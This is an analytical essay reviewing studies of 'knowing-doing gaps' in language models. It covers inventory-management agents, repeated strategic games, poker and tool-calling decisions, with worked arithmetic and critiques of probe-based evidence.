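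The rate has a second problem, which appears when we compare it with the weeks when something was wrong and the agent didn't name it:

| Model | Stockout rate, problem named | Stockout rate, problem missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

Every model ran out of stock more often when it had named the problem. Severe problems are both easier to notice and more likely to cause stockouts, which Deb and Krishnan call a severity confound, so this pattern doesn't mean that diagnosis does harm.

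An agent whose diagnoses have no effect can easily produce the same pattern. Suppose it faces 100 mild weeks and 100 severe ones. It notices the problem in half of the mild weeks and 90% of the severe ones, and it runs out of stock in 10% of the mild weeks and 40% of the severe ones whether it notices or not. Among the 140 weeks when it notices, there are 5 + 36 = 41 stockouts, or 29%. Among the 60 when it doesn't, there are 5 + 4 = 9, or 15%. These rates are close to the real ones, and similar rates could also occur if the diagnoses prevented some stockouts.

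Timing also makes the rate harder to interpret. Even air freight takes a week, so an agent that notices a problem in week 18 can't order anything in time to prevent a stockout that week. During a long congestion, the agent could have acted on what it wrote in earlier weeks, so the 34–43% rate is more informative than the rates for short shocks. But Deb and Krishnan give no stockout rate for the oracle, and a sensible policy sometimes allows a stockout because preventing it would cost more.

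The fixed seeds allow a better comparison because all four models faced the same port conditions in week 18 of seed 1. Researchers could compare models that named the congestion with those that didn't, starting from similar stock levels. They could also include the port's true state in the weekly report for half the runs and measure how much costs fell.

### Claude Sonnet 5 stops ordering

Deb and Krishnan chose seed 1 as an example of too weak a response. The port was congested from week 17 to week 24, and demand rose in week 20. Claude Sonnet 5 noticed the port trouble in week 16 and skipped its sea order, planning to "reassess next week once conditions hopefully ease". Its later orders were then delayed by the congestion. By week 22 its shelves had been empty for two weeks, but it ordered nothing because it had 104 units in transit and "ordering more now would only add to an already oversized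 pipeline". Weeks 21 to 24 each ended with no stock and cost between $660 and $823.

The model showed what looks like a clear knowing-doing gap when it counted the units stuck at the port as four to five weeks of cover, despite having written that the port was congested. Still, it was probably right to refuse to order more by sea in week 22. A new shipment couldn't have arrived before week 25, when the congestion cleared and the trapped units landed, and the simulation ended a week later. Demand averaged about 30 units a week, so the 104 trapped units were already more than enough for the last two weeks.

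Only air freight could have brought in more stock before then, so the costly mistakes were probably using too little of it or preparing too little in earlier weeks. The model may also have missed part of the problem. It treated 104 units as four to five weeks of cover, which implies sales of 21 to 26 a week, below the demand at the time. The week still counts as correctly diagnosed because the model only had to name one of the real problems.

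This run had a skill of 0.26, so the agent that "froze" still spent less than the simple rule. Claude Sonnet 5 did best on the seeds with long congestion, where its skill averaged 0.70 and never fell below zero.

### DeepSeek buys too much

On seed 25, the canal closed for weeks 4 and 5. In week 4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote "Disruption confirmed", locked its freight rate for four weeks, flew in extra units and soon had 80 more units on order, on top of 117 already in transit. Together these would cover nearly ten weeks of normal sales. The canal reopened in week 6, but the model had already bought the goods. It finished with a skill of −1.45.

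Deb and Krishnan find no detection error here, although "confirmed" was too strong unless the model had paid for a report on the canal. According to the prompt, a false alarm looks identical to a real closure in the first week. Under the simulation's probabilities, a sudden collapse in traffic is a real closure about 71% of the time (0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.20)). The model couldn't know that the closure would be short, but the oracle couldn't either, and it spent far less on the same seed.

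The diagnosis doesn't explain all the extra stock, either. The 117 units already on the way equaled nearly six weeks of normal sales, which suggests that DeepSeek had started ordering too much before the closure.

Claude Sonnet 5 overspent too. On each of the nine seeds where it did worse than the simple rule, its air freight bill was larger than its shortfall. About nine in ten of those air orders coincided with a real disruption, so false alarms can't explain most of them.

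Recognising a disruption isn't enough to justify air freight. Air freight costs $15 a unit and a missed sale costs $20, so if an unsold unit is worth nothing, flying one in pays only when there is at least a 75% chance that the company would otherwise miss a sale. The threshold is somewhat lower if the unit can replace a later sea order. The agent has to estimate the chance of a missed sale from its stock, expected deliveries, likely demand and the state of the port.

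### When doing nothing is correct

GPT-5.4 seemed to make the opposite mistake. On 63% of the seeds with serious quality problems, it never inspected a delivery, and on 87% of those with a price spike, it never locked its freight rate, even though it named these problems in its rationales. Deb and Krishnan describe this as underusing the available protection.

The prices suggest that many of these omissions were sensible. When quality is at its worst, 6% of units are defective, so a delivery of 20 contains 1.2 defective units on average. An inspection saves about 70% of them, or 0.84 units. Each one saves $15 in repairs and at most $20 for a missed sale:

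0.84 × (15 + 20) ≈ $29

Even if every rescued unit prevents a missed sale, a $40 inspection is worth it only if the delivery contains at least 28 units.

Locking the freight rate has a similar drawback, because it fixes the *current* rate. Shipping costs about four times the normal amount during a spike, so an agent that waits until it recognises the spike would lock in the high price. The useful time to lock is before the spike, when the agent can't be sure one is coming.

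In these cases, a quality problem isn't a reason to inspect, so a model that correctly diagnoses one and doesn't act on it isn't showing a knowing-doing gap. GPT-5.4 also had the highest skill of the four models, which would be surprising if its omissions were expensive.

### Which explanation fits?

Ignorance explains more of these results than the detection rates suggest, because a model can name a problem without knowing how long it will last or what to do about it. Port congestion lasts about five weeks on average in this simulation, but the models, unlike the oracle, didn't have the probabilities that determine this. A manager who expects congestion to clear next week will order differently from one who expects five more weeks of it, even though both would report that the port is congested.

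Researchers could test this by adding the oracle's belief and the probabilities the oracle uses to look ahead to the agent's weekly report. If the agent's costs then fell close to the oracle's, the main problem would have been that the agent lacked this information.

But weak competence probably explains much of the rest. The prompt listed the prices and lead times, and DeepSeek could see how many units it had in transit when it ordered more. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026), a study of language models in inventory control, offers similar evidence. Its language model fell further behind a mathematical optimiser when deliveries took seven days instead of one, because more of the stock was in transit and harder to manage. It also argues that a lack of information wasn't the model's only problem.

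The evidence that the models pursued a different goal is weaker. An agent that cared more about full shelves than low costs would overspend as DeepSeek did, and the low stockout rates of DeepSeek and Grok are compatible with this explanation. It fits Claude Sonnet 5 poorly, because that model bought too much air freight on some seeds but left its shelves empty for four weeks on another.

Changing the prices would help separate these explanations for DeepSeek and Grok. If a missed sale cost $5 instead of $20, flying in a unit for $15 would always lose money. A model that had only misjudged the chance of a stockout should then stop using air freight, because that chance would no longer matter. A model that kept flying in goods might be trying to keep the shelves full, or it might have learned to respond to every disruption the same way without checking the price.

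## Strategic games: predicting the other player and not acting on the prediction

In a strategic game, the result depends partly on another player's choice, so playing well usually requires predicting that choice. Researchers can ask a model for its prediction, work out the best reply to it, and compare that reply with the model's own move.

Some games don't even need the prediction. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had models play repeated games in which both players choose A or B at the same time. One of their prompts gives the model these payoffs:

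| | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Model chooses A | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Model chooses B | 9.6 | 7.9 |

A *best response* is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what a player believes the other will do. Here B has the higher payoff in both columns, so it is the best response to any belief.

Now change the 9.6 to 1.0. A is better against an opponent who chooses A, and B is better against one who chooses B, so the model needs a prediction. If the opponent has chosen A in seven rounds out of ten, the expected payoffs are

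A: 0.7 × 4.2 + 0.3 × 4.4 = 4.26

B: 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 7.9 = 3.07

and the best response is A. A model that predicts A 70% of the time and then chooses B has a knowing-doing gap, provided that it wants the points.

### GPT-4 and the partner who took turns

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on a game called Battle of the Sexes. Two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other prefers ballet. If both chose football, GPT-4 got 10 points and its partner got 7. If both chose ballet, the scores were reversed, and if they chose differently, neither got any points. The prompt called the options F and J, and GPT-4 had to answer with a single letter.

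People who play this game repeatedly often take turns. The team wrote a simple program that alternated between the two options, starting with football, and had it play ten rounds with GPT-4. GPT-4 chose football every time. The two made the same choice in only five rounds, so GPT-4 earned 50 points, whereas taking turns would have earned it 85.

To see whether GPT-4 had missed the pattern, the team asked it to predict its partner's next move. Its predictions matched the alternation from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when it read the same game as an outside observer.

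Suppose GPT-4 had chosen football for the first four rounds and then acted on its predictions. It would have earned 71 points, which splits the loss in two:

85 − 50 = (85 − 71) + (71 − 50)

The model lost 14 points before it could predict the pattern and 21 points afterwards. This split is approximate, because the predictions come from a separate run in which the question drew attention to the partner's moves.

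GPT-4 chose football in the tenth and final round, even though its partner was due to choose ballet, and got nothing. In earlier rounds, choosing football every time could have been a bargaining tactic, where a player gives up some points in the hope that the partner will give in later. That can't explain the tenth round, because the players knew it was the last.

When the team changed the payoffs so that GPT-4 preferred the other option, it chose that option every time, so it wasn't attached to a particular letter either. It seems to have looked for its own largest payoff and ignored what its partner was doing.

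The gap mostly closed when the team asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before choosing its own. GPT-4 then took turns from round 5, about as soon as it could predict the pattern. Ignorance is a poor explanation for the earlier failure, because the extra step gave GPT-4 no new information about its partner. A different goal is also a poor explanation, because taking turns earned GPT-4 more points and was kinder to its partner. Weak competence fits best, especially since GPT-4 previously had to answer without writing anything first.

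In an experiment with 195 people, those who played with the version that predicted first also coordinated more often and scored higher than those who played with ordinary GPT-4.

This result is old and concerns an old model. Akata, Schulz and colleagues first reported it in a 2023 preprint of the same title. *FAIRGAME* (2025) used a repeated version of the same game, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly, GPT-4o did moderately well and Llama 3.1 405B mostly failed. These scores don't show what the models predicted, so a failure to coordinate may or may not be a knowing-doing gap.

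The problem also occurs outside this game. *Bridging the Gap between Theory of Mind and Action in LLMs* (2026) introduces ToMA, a benchmark that compares what models infer about other people's mental states with how they then act. It reports that models infer these states correctly and still choose actions that don't fit them, in both cooperative and competitive settings. The paper proposes having the model analyse the other side's perspective before it acts, which is similar to the remedy that worked on GPT-4.

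### Beliefs in three games

Sobotka and colleagues looked for predictions in the models' activations as well as their answers. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b, the model used in the maze. Besides the two-action games, they used a simplified poker game and a party game called The Chameleon. In the poker game, three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet on who has the highest. In The Chameleon, all the players but one know a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and they then vote on who doesn't know the word.

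In each game, the team trained probes on the model's activations just before it acted, to decode hidden facts such as how often the opponent chooses A or which card another player holds. They also asked the model about the same facts. The decoded answers were more accurate than the stated ones in four of the five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the team had to use a cruder decoding method.

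The comparison somewhat favours the probes, which were trained on thousands of games labelled with the correct answers, while the models had no such practice. In the two-action games, the opponent chose A with a fixed probability, and a linear formula that used only the moves and payoffs in the prompt predicted that probability almost as well as the probe did. The same kind of formula did no better than chance at identifying which of two types of opponent the model was facing. The probe did better than chance, so in that case the model had computed more than a tally of moves.

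More complicated inferences were less reliable. The probes for the two larger models identified the opponent's type more than 75% of the time when the types differed only in how often they chose A. When each type had one strategy for "red" rounds and another for "blue" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%. So some of the models' bad play in complicated games probably results from wrong predictions.

### What the 95% figure means

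The central result comes from the two-action games, where the decoded predictions were good. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that a player who always made the best response to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model did in about 95% of games.

The models chose wrongly in fewer than 95% of the games, because a game can count towards that figure even when the model strongly favours the better action. A language model gives each possible letter a probability, and the team compared the payoff of the best response with the average payoff under those probabilities. If a model gives the better action 98% and the worse one 2%, always choosing the better action still earns slightly more, so the game counts.

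The size of the improvement is more informative. Put random choice at 0% and the best response to the opponent's true strategy at 100%:

| How the player chooses | Position on the scale |
|---|---|
| At random | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B's own play | 34% |
| Best response to the belief decoded from Llama | about 98% |
| Best response to the true strategy | 100% |

A player would get Llama's 34% by choosing the better action about two-thirds of the time, if its mistakes were equally common at high and low stakes. Acting on the decoded belief would have recovered almost all of the shortfall, so ignorance of the opponent's strategy explains hardly any of it. The best response to a model's stated belief also earned more than the model's own play.

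But these averages include many games in which the best action doesn't depend on what the opponent does. The team drew the payoffs at random, so in half of all games, on average, one action is better in both columns, as in the first table above. A model that chooses the worse action in such a game has failed to read or use the payoff table, and predicting the opponent perfectly wouldn't have helped. Reporting the two kinds of game separately would show how much of the gap comes from models failing to act on their predictions.

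The history in the prompt may also have misled the models. In the games used to train the probes, both players' past moves were random, including those the prompt attributed to the model. In the printed example with the 9.6 payoff, "you" played A in rounds 2 and 8 and earned 4.2 each time. If the payoff comparison used similar histories, the models were continuing a record of bad play, and some may have copied it, much as Gemma 2 2B copied repeated button presses.

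### A preference for the letter A

When A was the best response to the decoded belief, Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9. When B was the best response, Llama gave B a lower probability, which varied widely from game to game. Llama still favored the letter A when the team listed B first.

This preference for one letter is strong evidence against a hidden goal in these games. A model with the goal of helping its opponent or avoiding risk would choose A in some games and B in others, depending on the payoffs. GPT-4's preference for football was different because it changed with the payoffs.

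If the models had good beliefs but failed to use them when choosing, stating those beliefs in the prompt should help. Sobotka and colleagues tried this in all three games. The models' choices changed a lot and their preference for A weakened, but their payoffs didn't consistently improve.

In the card game and The Chameleon, the beliefs are uncertain, so acting on them may not improve play. That explanation works less well for the two-action games, where the decoded belief was good enough for nearly ideal play. In those games, the model still had to multiply the probabilities by the payoffs, add the results and compare two totals while writing only a letter. Giving Llama the two totals as well (4.26 for A and 3.07 for B in the earlier example) would show whether the arithmetic was the obstacle. It was if Llama then chose the letter with the higher total, whether that is A or B. If Llama still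 leaned towards A, the problem would lie in the choice itself.

The team also edited the activations along the direction the probe had found, to try to make the model act as if it faced a different opponent. In the two-action games, this moved the model's choices closer to how it played against such an opponent in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The edit had no reliable effect on gpt-oss-20b in the card game or on any of the models in The Chameleon. As in the maze, editing the activations did not always control the model's behavior, even when a probe could read the relevant information from them. Sobotka and colleagues accept that the model may base its choice on a wider pattern of activations that the probe only partly captures.

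Llama seemed to play much better when the prompt gave two possible payoff tables for the game and the opponent's strategy depended on which one applied. It chose the best response 94% of the time, but that score may come from ties between its two actions. Each opponent played its part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing alone. If that equilibrium involves mixing A and B, the opponent mixes them in the proportions that make the model's two actions equally good. In the printed example, the first type of opponent would choose A about 51% of the time, and either reply would earn the model about 6.4 points. Which reply counts as "best" then depends on rounding or on how the scoring program breaks ties.

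### The gap in newer models

Sobotka and colleagues ran the tests that don't require access to model activations on three newer models. GPT-5.4 mini answered directly, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could reason in writing first. In two-action games, the best response to GPT-5.4 mini's stated belief would have raised its expected payoff in only 8.5% of trials. With three actions, the figure rose to 28.1%.

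The fall from 95% to 8.5% probably overstates the progress. When a model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, there are few tiny improvements left to count, so some of the change may come from GPT-5.4 mini being more decisive. The rise from 8.5% to 28.1% within one model is harder to dismiss and is consistent with weak competence, because a third action adds another total to work out and compare but gives the model no new reason to choose based on anything other than points.

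GPT-5.4 mini also favoured one letter, B. The two reasoning models mostly lost this bias. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down its belief about the opponent while reasoning, which is roughly what Akata and colleagues had to ask GPT-4 to do. The payoff comparison covered only GPT-5.4 mini, so it doesn't show whether written reasoning closes the rest of the gap.

### Poker and the step before the decision

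In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) list three recurring flaws in how models play poker when they write out their reasoning: reliance on rules of thumb, factual misunderstandings, and a knowing-doing gap. To measure the gap, they prompted a judge to read the reasoning and the final action and score their agreement from 0 to 2. A model whose reasoning points clearly to folding but who then calls gets 0.

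Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, divides the gap into two failures: a model can fail to draw the right conclusion from its reasoning, or it can reach a conclusion and then do something else. Wang had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner play Texas Hold'em in a simulator and compared the decision each model announced with the action it took.

The mismatch rate depended heavily on how Wang identified the announced decision. A program that searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last one found mismatches in 26.4% of Haiku's decisions and 22.0% of Gemini's. When the models had to write their decision on a labelled line, the rates fell to 0.7% for Haiku and 1.8% for Gemini, and DeepSeek's was 1.4%. The first method failed because models mention several options while reasoning. If a model writes that it could raise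 but a call is safer, the program can pick the wrong one.

This is a useful warning about measuring gaps from free text, but it doesn't discredit the result from Lin and colleagues, whose judge reads the whole argument. The low rates are also less impressive than they look, because the labelled line comes immediately before the action and a model only has to repeat a word it has just written.

To study the earlier step, Wang had Haiku write four lines before each action: its *equity* (roughly its chance of winning the hand), the *pot odds*, the rule and its decision. Pot odds compare the cost of staying in with what there is to win:

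pot odds = amount to call ÷ (pot + amount to call)

A player who must pay 10 to stay in for a pot of 50 has pot odds of 10 ÷ 60, or about 0.167. The prompt's rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku correctly gave its equity as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167, copied out the rule, and then announced a call, although the rule required a raise. Haiku explained that the hand had only "marginal strength against multiple opponents".

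Haiku's decision differed from the one Wang's program calculated in 731 of 1,928 cases. Wang could analyse 653 of these:

| Source of the error | Share of Haiku's errors |
|---|---|
| Equity estimate too far off | 37.8% |
| Decision didn't follow from Haiku's own numbers and rule | 33.4% |
| Close to the threshold | 28.8% |

The first row looks like ignorance, since Haiku misjudged its chances. The second row shows a knowing-doing gap, so Wang has found where the gap arises rather than shown that it is absent. Gemma's printed response in the bandit game went wrong at the same step.

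### Is Haiku too cautious?

In 99.5% of the cases in the second row, the rule required a raise and Haiku took a more passive action. Wang argues that a model unable to compare two numbers would make mistakes in both directions, so Haiku must have let caution override the rule.

The rule itself may produce much of this pattern. When nobody has bet, calling costs nothing and the pot odds are zero, so the rule requires a raise with any hand that has more than a 5% chance of winning. Any other move is more passive than a raise. To show that Haiku leans towards caution, we would also need to know what share of the time it raised when the rule required it to fold or call.

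That also makes it less clear that Haiku was wrong. Wang's prompts present the model as an expert player trying to win chips, and an expert wouldn't raise with almost every hand. Wang is right that Haiku's decision contradicted its stated rule, whether or not the rule is good. But Haiku could have contradicted the rule because it was trying to win the hand instead of applying a crude formula, which would be a mild version of the goal reading.

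Another experiment partly supports this. Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and to raise even with weak-looking hands. The share of decisions that broke the rule fell from 13.9% to 6.8%. The instruction didn't teach Haiku to compare numbers, so in about half the cases where it had broken the rule, it must have been able to follow it all along. The remaining 6.8% are harder to explain by conflicting aims, since Wang had now told Haiku which aim came first.

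DeepSeek broke its own rule in about 3% of decisions, compared with 11% for Haiku. DeepSeek's errors came mainly from poor equity estimates and close calls, so the two models needed different help.

Wang also reports that putting a rule in the prompt, without the four lines, didn't reliably improve play. But the rule in that prompt was to "call or raise" when the model's equity exceeded the pot odds, while the scoring program usually accepted only a raise. A model that called with a strong hand followed the rule and still lost marks, so the result is weak evidence about whether models follow a rule they have just read.

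### When is cooperation a mistake?

Haiku's caution could be a mistake or intentional, and the same ambiguity is harder to resolve in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version Akata and colleagues used, each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

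After its partner defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated again. To test whether it had missed the partner's return to cooperation, researchers told it in advance that the partner would defect once and cooperate in every other round. GPT-4 then defected in all ten rounds. If the partner defects in the first round, this earns 5 + 9 × 10 = 95 points, compared with 5 + 9 × 8 = 77 for defecting once and then cooperating. GPT-4's choice may have been ungenerous, but it was consistent with what it had been told and earned it more points.

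When told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again. In each round where the other player also cooperated, GPT-4 earned 2 points less than it would have by defecting. Even so, this wasn't a knowing-doing gap, because the basic prompt described the payoffs without telling GPT-4 to maximise its own.

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) did give the model a goal, which was to "get the highest possible number of points in the long run". Before interpreting its play, they also checked that it understood the game by asking about the rules (the lowest payoff in a single round), the history (what a player chose in round 5) and the current state (a player's total so far). Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 mostly scored between 0.8 and 1.0 for accuracy. Llama 2 had done much worse on the totals with an earlier prompt that made it add up the scores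 itself, and it improved when the team put the totals in the prompt.

Each model then played 100-round games against an opponent that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Such an opponent never rewards cooperation or punishes defection, so defecting is always better. With Akata and colleagues' payoffs, for example, if the opponent cooperates 90% of the time, cooperating earns 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 points per round on average and defecting earns 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5.

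Llama 2 hardly cooperated with opponents that cooperated less than 40% of the time, but it cooperated more with friendlier ones. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds even with mostly hostile opponents. Llama 3 cooperated in less than 30% of rounds unless the opponent always cooperated, in which case it cooperated nearly every time.

The comprehension check rules out some misunderstandings, such as mixing up the payoffs. It doesn't show that the models knew they would score more by defecting, because none of the questions covered whether the opponent would respond to their choices. The models had to infer that from the last ten rounds. If you suspect that your partner will retaliate, cooperating is a sensible way to earn points in the long run. This can explain why Llama 3 cooperated with a partner that never defected, since the model had little evidence of how that partner would respond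 to defection. A fairer check would have included a question about which action would earn more against this opponent over the remaining rounds.

Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 learned to defect within about ten rounds. When the prompt contained the full history, though, it gradually returned to cooperating, and after round 50 it always cooperated, earning the lowest payoff in the game. With only the last ten rounds in the prompt, it kept defecting. Fontana and colleagues suggest that the return to cooperation came from a bias towards positive-sounding options combined with difficulty handling long prompts. It looks mainly like an error, because a settled preference for cooperation shouldn't depend on how much history the prompt contains.

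Reasoning can change what a model aims at as well as correct its mistakes, so testing models with and without it does not reliably separate mistakes from preferences. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models with and without explicit reasoning in six games about cooperation and punishment, and found that the reasoning models cooperated less. The other models' cooperation may have been partly a mistake, or reasoning may have changed what the models aimed at, for instance by leading them to treat each game as a puzzle about maximising their own score.

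Instructions can also change the aim of a model's play. Phelps and Russell (2025) gave GPT-3.5 prompts that described altruistic, selfish or competitive attitudes, and its play reflected those attitudes to some extent, according to *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*. A tendency that a sentence can change may still be a preference, but treating it as a fixed trait of the model would be risky.

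Another possibility is that the model plays as people do because it learned from their writing. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models reproduce the overall pattern of human cooperation. People often cooperate in these games, so a model that imitated them would cooperate too, even if it calculated its own payoff correctly and gave no weight to its partner's.

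To test whether a model cooperates by mistake or by preference, researchers should first rule out other explanations. The prompt could describe a single round, tell the model to maximise only its own points, and ask which action does that. If the model answers correctly but still cooperates, researchers could raise the partner's payoff from cooperation, say from 8 points to 80, and leave the model's own payoffs unchanged. A model that had misjudged its own payoff would have no reason to change its choice, but one that values the partner's points should cooperate more often. A model that imitates people might also cooperate more often, because people tend to be more generous when a small sacrifice helps someone a lot.

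## One-step decisions: calling a tool, declining to guess, choosing a treatment

Researchers have reported knowing-doing gaps in tool use, forecasting and medicine even when a model gets one question and makes one decision. These reports suggest that long histories don't cause every gap, although an agent that runs a warehouse for 26 weeks can lose track of what it has ordered, and a bandit player can fall into repeating its last choice. In some of the one-decision experiments, however, it's doubtful that the model had the knowledge in the first place.

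### When does a model need a calculator?

A language model that can call a calculator has to decide when to use it. It can safely add 21 and 59 without one, but it risks an error if it multiplies 867 by 671 unaided. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this decision in four small open models. The models had a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for the 817 factual questions in the TruthfulQA test.

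In earlier studies, people or a stronger model decided which questions needed a tool, but one model may need a tool for a sum that another can do without one. Cheng and colleagues instead ran each model on each question ten times without tools. They counted the tool as unnecessary for that model if all ten answers were right, and as necessary if any were wrong. They then offered the tool and recorded whether the model called it.

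Need and action didn't match in 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems, depending on the model, and in 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. The published counts also show how often each model called the tool when it needed it and when it didn't:

| Model | Arithmetic: mismatch | Called when needed | Called when not needed | TruthfulQA: mismatch | Called when needed | Called when not needed |
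|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | 76% | 45% | 31.1% | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 30% | 15% | 41.8% | 40% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.5% | 26% | 14% | 30.8% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.0% | 25% | 31% | 32.8% | 26% | 17% |

In arithmetic, Qwen3-8B's mistakes were mostly unnecessary calculator calls, while the other three models more often failed to call the calculator when they needed it. The smallest model was slightly less likely to use the calculator on problems it couldn't reliably solve than on those it could. On TruthfulQA, every model would have matched its needs better by never searching.

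Some of these mismatches aren't mistakes. If calls are free, checking an easy sum on a calculator does no harm, and needless calls make up 38.2 of Qwen3-8B's 41.7 percentage points of mismatch. The labels are also noisy. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time will get all ten tries right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so the same problem could easily receive either label.

### Did the models know they needed it?

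A mismatch could mean that the model didn't recognise its need for the tool, or that it recognised the need but didn't act on it. To separate the two, Cheng and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the tool was necessary from the model's activations just before it responded. They treated the probe's output as the model's own view and, for each question, compared it with the true need and with the model's action.

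Cheng and colleagues traced Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B this way. In most of the mismatches, the probe's reading was correct but the model acted against it. They conclude that the models usually recognised when they needed a tool but failed to call one.

The method would give much the same result for any accurate probe, whether or not it had found the model's view. Suppose a probe is right on 90% of questions, the model's action is wrong on 40%, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. Then

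probe right, action wrong: 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%

probe wrong, action wrong: 0.1 × 0.4 = 4%

Nine-tenths of the mismatches now appear to come from the second stage. But a program that guessed whether a problem needs a calculator by counting its digits could produce the same pattern, even though its guesses would not be the model's beliefs.

The probe may be doing something similar. Researchers trained it on whether the model had failed without the tool, and long multiplications cause more failures than short additions. The model's activations must encode the digits of 867 × 671 for it to attempt the problem, so a probe can learn that such problems tend to go wrong even if the model doesn't represent its own likelihood of failure. Cheng and colleagues accept that difficulty is much more visible on the surface of an arithmetic problem than in the wording of a factual question. Their probes were weaker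 on TruthfulQA, as we would expect if this objection is right.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how far difficulty alone can take a probe. The usual score for a probe is its AUROC. In this case, it is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score splits into two parts:

overall AUROC = λ × (AUROC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between questions)

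Here λ is the share of success–failure pairs in which both attempts are at the same question. A score that depends only on the question gives both attempts the same value, so its AUROC within questions is exactly 0.5. If the data contain only one attempt per question, λ is 0 and the overall AUROC can't show whether the probe learned anything beyond which questions are hard.

A measure of difficulty that did not use the attempt reached an AUROC of 0.873 on 192,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1. Bulut also rebuilt a published type of probe that reads the first few tokens of a model's reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.849 overall but 0.496, no better than chance, among answers to the same question. Cheng and colleagues gave each question a single label per model, so their design does not include this comparison.

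Some evidence points the other way. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used probes to decode the need for a tool, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. The probes still scored at least 0.83 on easy, medium and hard tasks separately, so they weren't just telling easy tasks from hard ones. But each difficulty level mixed 15 kinds of task, from naming capital cities to identifying prime numbers, so a probe could learn which kinds the model usually fails.

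*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also reports that a model's hidden states predict whether its answer will be right before it answers. On a logic task, they did so even among attempts at the same question, so question difficulty can't explain the result. But most of the signal appeared after the model started reasoning, and the prompt alone predicted little beyond difficulty. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, read the activations before the model had written anything.

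The questions on which the four models differ could help test this interpretation. If one model needs a calculator for a problem and another doesn't, the probe should give similar readings for both if it measures general difficulty, but different readings if it measures how each model represents its own abilities.

### Information that a model may not use

Even if a probe could perfectly read whether the model needs a tool, that wouldn't show that the model uses this information when deciding whether to call it. Cheng and colleagues trained a second probe to predict whether the model was about to call the tool. In the last layers, the two probes' directions were almost at right angles. They think this explains why recognising a need doesn't lead to a call. But the models' calls had little to do with their needs, so probes trained to predict each would probably find unrelated directions anyway,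 and the angle mostly reflects that mismatch.

Editing the activations along the second direction reversed the model's decision in at least 94.5% of the arithmetic mismatches tested. The researchers didn't edit along the necessity direction, arguing that no output reveals what a model recognises internally. But they could have checked whether pushing a model towards "tool needed" made it call the calculator more often.

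*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) tests whether a model's internal representation of a problem's difficulty affects how long it reasons. A probe could read difficulty at every layer, though surface features of the text accounted for about half of the variation in its readings. When the researchers pushed a Qwen model's activations towards "harder", probes at later layers detected the change, but the model didn't reason for any longer. Its information about difficulty apparently didn't influence how much effort it spent, at least along that direction.

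A program outside the model can still make use of a probe. When Cheng and colleagues had the harness force or block a tool call according to the probe's reading, mismatches on new arithmetic problems fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B. Sun and colleagues used a gentler method, starting the model's reply with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question." This cut tool calls by 38% on average and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. In both cases an outside program connects the information to the action, so the improvement doesn't show that the model had been ignoring its own belief.

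### Asking first can fail

A simpler remedy is to ask the model, before it starts, whether it needs a tool. Asking GPT-4 to predict its partner's move worked well in the football-and-ballet game, and the same approach would show what tool-using models can state about themselves.

Cheng and colleagues tried it by having each model answer "yes" or "no" before responding to the original question. They scored the answers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the model's real needs. On arithmetic, the four models scored between 0.07 and 0.23. Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" to every TruthfulQA question, although it had failed at least once on 28% of them.

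The models mostly acted on these poor answers. Qwen3-8B acted against its own "yes" or "no" on only 2% of the arithmetic problems, and Llama-3.1-8B never searched after answering that it didn't need to. Qwen3-4B was the main exception, acting against its own answer on 36% of the factual questions.

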